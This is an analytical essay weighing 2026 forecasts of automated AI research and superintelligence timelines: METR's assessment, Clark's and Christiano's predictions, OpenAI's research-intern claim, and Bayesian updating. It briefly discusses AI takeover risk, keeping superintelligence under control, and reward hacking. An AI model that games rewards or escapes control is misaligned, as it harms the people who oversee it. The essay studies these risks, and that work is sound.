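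That starting assumption is the one most worth arguing about. The evidence for it includes preliminary results from P-Zero Research, a group that tests research taste, in which Claude Opus 5 did about as well as human experts. But P-Zero used tasks with verifiable answers, and agents showed much worse judgement in tests of open-ended research. A model can be good at predicting which of several training recipes will score best and still be bad at deciding what to measure.

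The February date may also be unreliable because of how it was produced. The forecasters ran their model with many combinations of settings and kept the runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November. Those were among the fastest runs the model could produce, and they may be fast for the wrong reasons. When the forecasters also required the speedup to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the dates moved later. They say they could not work out why their model had been wrong, and that they published in a hurry because the subject was urgent.

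None of the methods in the update's summary uses results from alignment agents. The authors cite alignment there as a reason to pause, because they think companies are not on track to align a SAR.

### What Clark took from the alignment agents

In *Import AI 455*, the May 2026 newsletter that carried *Automating AI Research*, Clark forecast a different milestone, a frontier model that can train its own successor with no human involved. A company could have such a model and still do better with good human researchers, so this milestone is probably easier to reach than SAR. Clark put the chance at 60% or more by the end of 2028 and 30% for 2027. He favored the later date because research might need unorthodox ideas, which AI had not yet produced in any major way. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, which weakens that reservation, at least for mathematics.

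Clark's essay covers Anthropic's alignment experiment in one short paragraph. Most of the other tests in the essay had several results over time. For instance, Anthropic has repeatedly asked its models to speed up the training of a small language model, and the average speedup rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The alignment experiment had only one result, so Clark could not show a trend and relied on an analogy with the other tests.

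This analogy is weaker than it looks. On the other tests, early scores were low and then rose, but the alignment agents' score was already close to the maximum. Their weakness was that a method did not work on a production model, and a higher score on the same test would not fix that. Still, Clark's forecast hardly depends on the analogy.

Alignment has a larger role in the essay's warnings. Clark calculates that an alignment technique that is 99.9% accurate in each generation of AI would be about 95% accurate after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. The calculation assumes that errors accumulate and nobody corrects them, so it is more useful as an illustration of the danger than as a forecast.

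Clark also says that if no model has trained its successor by the end of 2028, this will reveal a fundamental deficiency in current methods. It is useful that the forecast specifies what would prove it wrong. But deliberate slowdowns could also make it fail, and OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026.

### Christiano, Sentinel and the plan to let AI solve alignment

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the standard way of training models on human preferences. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview by Patel (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. Superintelligence here means systems that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers proceed at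 full speed without precautions.

Christiano expects fixes for reward hacking and better ways of grading models' work to help for the next few generations of models. After that, in this forecast, no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. People would then have to depend on automated alignment research, hoping that AI systems find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

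Agents have made a good start on the near-term part of this, closing 96% of the gap on reward-hacking benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' study, though on a small model with a well-known fault. Christiano's hope for later is much harder to achieve. Agents would have to find an approach that nobody has thought of yet, and people would have to recognise that it was right while capabilities were rising faster than ever. The scored experiments provide very little evidence about whether that would work.

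According to Croxton (2026) in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, the forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. This cuts the remaining time by more than half, though a three-year revision sounds smaller than the AI Futures Project's.

### What developers predicted for themselves

AI companies have set public targets, and the deadline for one has already arrived. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026).

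On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first target, an AI research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The measurements show that by mid-August agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, but this figure doesn't measure the value of their work.

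The same measurements show that agents still relied on people, which the word "intern" does not convey. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a minimal share of agents' output, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI fairly met the target as it defined it, but this is further evidence about well-defined tasks, which agents were already known to do well.

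OpenAI writes that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher. On that view, general research ability would lead to automated alignment research. In 2023, the company had instead planned to build an alignment researcher first.

Anthropic has made a prediction that is harder to meet. It expects "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes as AI smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but considers it unlikely to come true. Only a few months are left, and in Hong's November tests even the newest public models fell short of what Epoch AI expects from an ordinary employee. Anthropic has stronger unreleased models, so the prediction could still come true in a way that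 outsiders would find hard to check.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that when leaders said something would take six months, it took between six and 18. If OpenAI's 18-month target for a full AI researcher also takes one to three times as long as stated, OpenAI would reach it between March 2028 and March 2031.

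### Arguments for slower forecasts

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the best case against the November updates. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then decided that people were updating too quickly. People with long timelines mostly doubt that a superhuman AI researcher would soon lead to AI that beats experts at everything, since companies lack the data to train AI for most other kinds of work. METR's assessment contains no evidence on this, so it gives people who expected AI to get stuck after automating AI research no reason to change their minds.

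This counts against the forecast for TED-AI, where the AI Futures Project treats the remaining work as more AI research of the same kind, but not against the forecast that SAR is likely in 2027.

Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic was running more experiments because it had more chips to run them on. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a main cause, but experiments use compute too. In Cotra's formula, which weights labour and experiment compute equally, labour needs a 6.25-fold uplift for algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast. If experiment compute were twice what the old trend would have supplied, labour would need only about a 3.1-fold uplift.

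In *AI Takeoff*, the pseudonymous ronbodkin (2026) altered the AI Futures Project's model to separate two kinds of research taste. "Transfer" is knowing which small-scale results will hold up in a large training run, and agents can learn it from repeated scores. "Validity" is knowing whether a score measures anything that matters, which is much harder to teach. When both improve at three standard deviations a year, the altered model puts TED-AI in June 2027, close to the original model's date. If validity improves at only half a standard deviation a year, the date moves to February 2029.

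Nobody has measured how fast validity improves, so neither number deserves much confidence. But the distinction matches the experiments, where agents were excellent at raising scores and poor at designing them. In this model, even such a pessimistic assumption about judgement delays TED-AI by only 20 months, so slow progress on fuzzy work is no reason to expect it to take decades.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz thinks anyone who gives superintelligence in 2027 a negligible chance is making a clear mistake, but worries that others now treat it as the default. Mowshowitz also argues that many forecasters were updating late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster research for months and people should have believed them before METR visited.

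This has some merit, although companies' accounts of their own speed deserve less trust than METR's. The forecasts have been unstable. FutureSearch, whose forecasters studied the *AI 2027* models, found that the *AI 2027* team moved its dates for a superhuman coder later during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in early 2026. Someone who adopts the latest forecast should expect to revise it within months, perhaps in the other direction.

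### How far a result should move a forecast

A piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it was more likely under that hypothesis. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that superintelligence is near. After they learn of a new result, Bayes' rule gives:

new probability = 0.2*a* / (0.2*a* + 0.8*b*)

Here *a* is the chance of seeing that result if superintelligence is near, and *b* is the chance of seeing it if not. These two invented examples show how much the difference between *a* and *b* matters:

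| Chance if near | Chance if not near | Belief if the result occurs | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 23% | 6% |
| 90% | 30% | 43% | 3% |

In the top row, the result was likely to happen anyway, so seeing it adds only three points. Not seeing it would have been much more informative. The scored alignment experiments belong roughly in this row. By April 2026, agents could already run hundreds of experiments and respond to scores, and Anthropic had chosen a problem that suited them. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2060 could have predicted that the agents would succeed. If they had failed to beat what two researchers achieved in a week of tuning, that would have been a good reason to doubt short timelines.

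Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* supports a high value for *b*. It estimates that AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The writer had expected a factor of about four. So AI can be extremely good at scored work and much worse at everything else, and we should expect it to succeed on a scored problem whether or not general research ability is close behind.

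Anyone who counts the agents' success should also count the method's failure on a production model. Suppose such a failure had a 50% chance if superintelligence is near and a 70% chance if not. Together, this failure and the success in the top row lower the probability that superintelligence is near from 20% to about 17%.

The measured speedup plausibly belongs nearer the bottom row, because it covers a leading company's overall progress and most people who expected slow progress did not expect it. But 30% may be too low for *b*, because other causes could also produce a steeper trend line, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the speedup to AI. If *b* is 60%, the same calculation gives 27%. The right value also depends on what "near" refers to. A real AI-driven doubling is strong evidence that companies will soon automate AI research, but weaker evidence about what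 follows, because an acceleration that will soon fade can look the same at first as one that will keep getting faster.

How strongly the speedup suggests that superintelligence is near depends on how much more likely it was in that case than otherwise. The AI Futures Project's most aggressive settings gave the speedup less than a 4% chance, but that figure alone doesn't determine how much a forecast should change. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that superintelligence is near. If the speedup had an 8% chance with superintelligence near and a 2% chance otherwise, its overall chance was 3.2%, and seeing it raises the probability to 50%. If it had a 3% chance either way, it was about as surprising, but the probability stays at 20% and the forecaster learns only that the model was wrong about uplift.

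### Counting the same evidence twice

Three independent results, each as strong as the one in the bottom row, would raise a 20% probability to 43%, then 69%, then 87%. If all three come from the same measurement, the probability should rise only to about 43%.

The November forecasts are open to this mistake. Most of the numbers behind the five methods in the table come from Anthropic or from METR's assessment of it, and the research taste method is a simplified version of the full model. If Anthropic's capabilities index overstates its recent progress, several of the dates will be too early together, and comparing them will not reveal the error. The same applies to August, when Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date for AC. Kokotajlo had chosen the inputs to all three. He did so without working out the answers first, but the forecasters admitted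 that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

The forecasters are not independent of each other either. They are well informed and sensibly talk to each other, but this means that five of them moving their dates in the same fortnight is closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Kokotajlo partly defers to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt on the doubling time for uplift, and he also drew on Greenblatt's private estimate for his figure for current uplift. In the essay on METR's assessment, Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with the modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Mowshowitz lists Christiano's new predictions among the reactions to METR.

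Claude's growing skill at running experiments helped its agents win on scored alignment problems, and it probably also helped speed up Anthropic's research, so these two pieces of evidence overlap as well. Someone who has already updated on METR's assessment should therefore update by even less than three points on the alignment results. A similar assessment inside OpenAI or Google DeepMind would be more informative than another analysis of Anthropic's data, especially if the assessors could publish their reasons.
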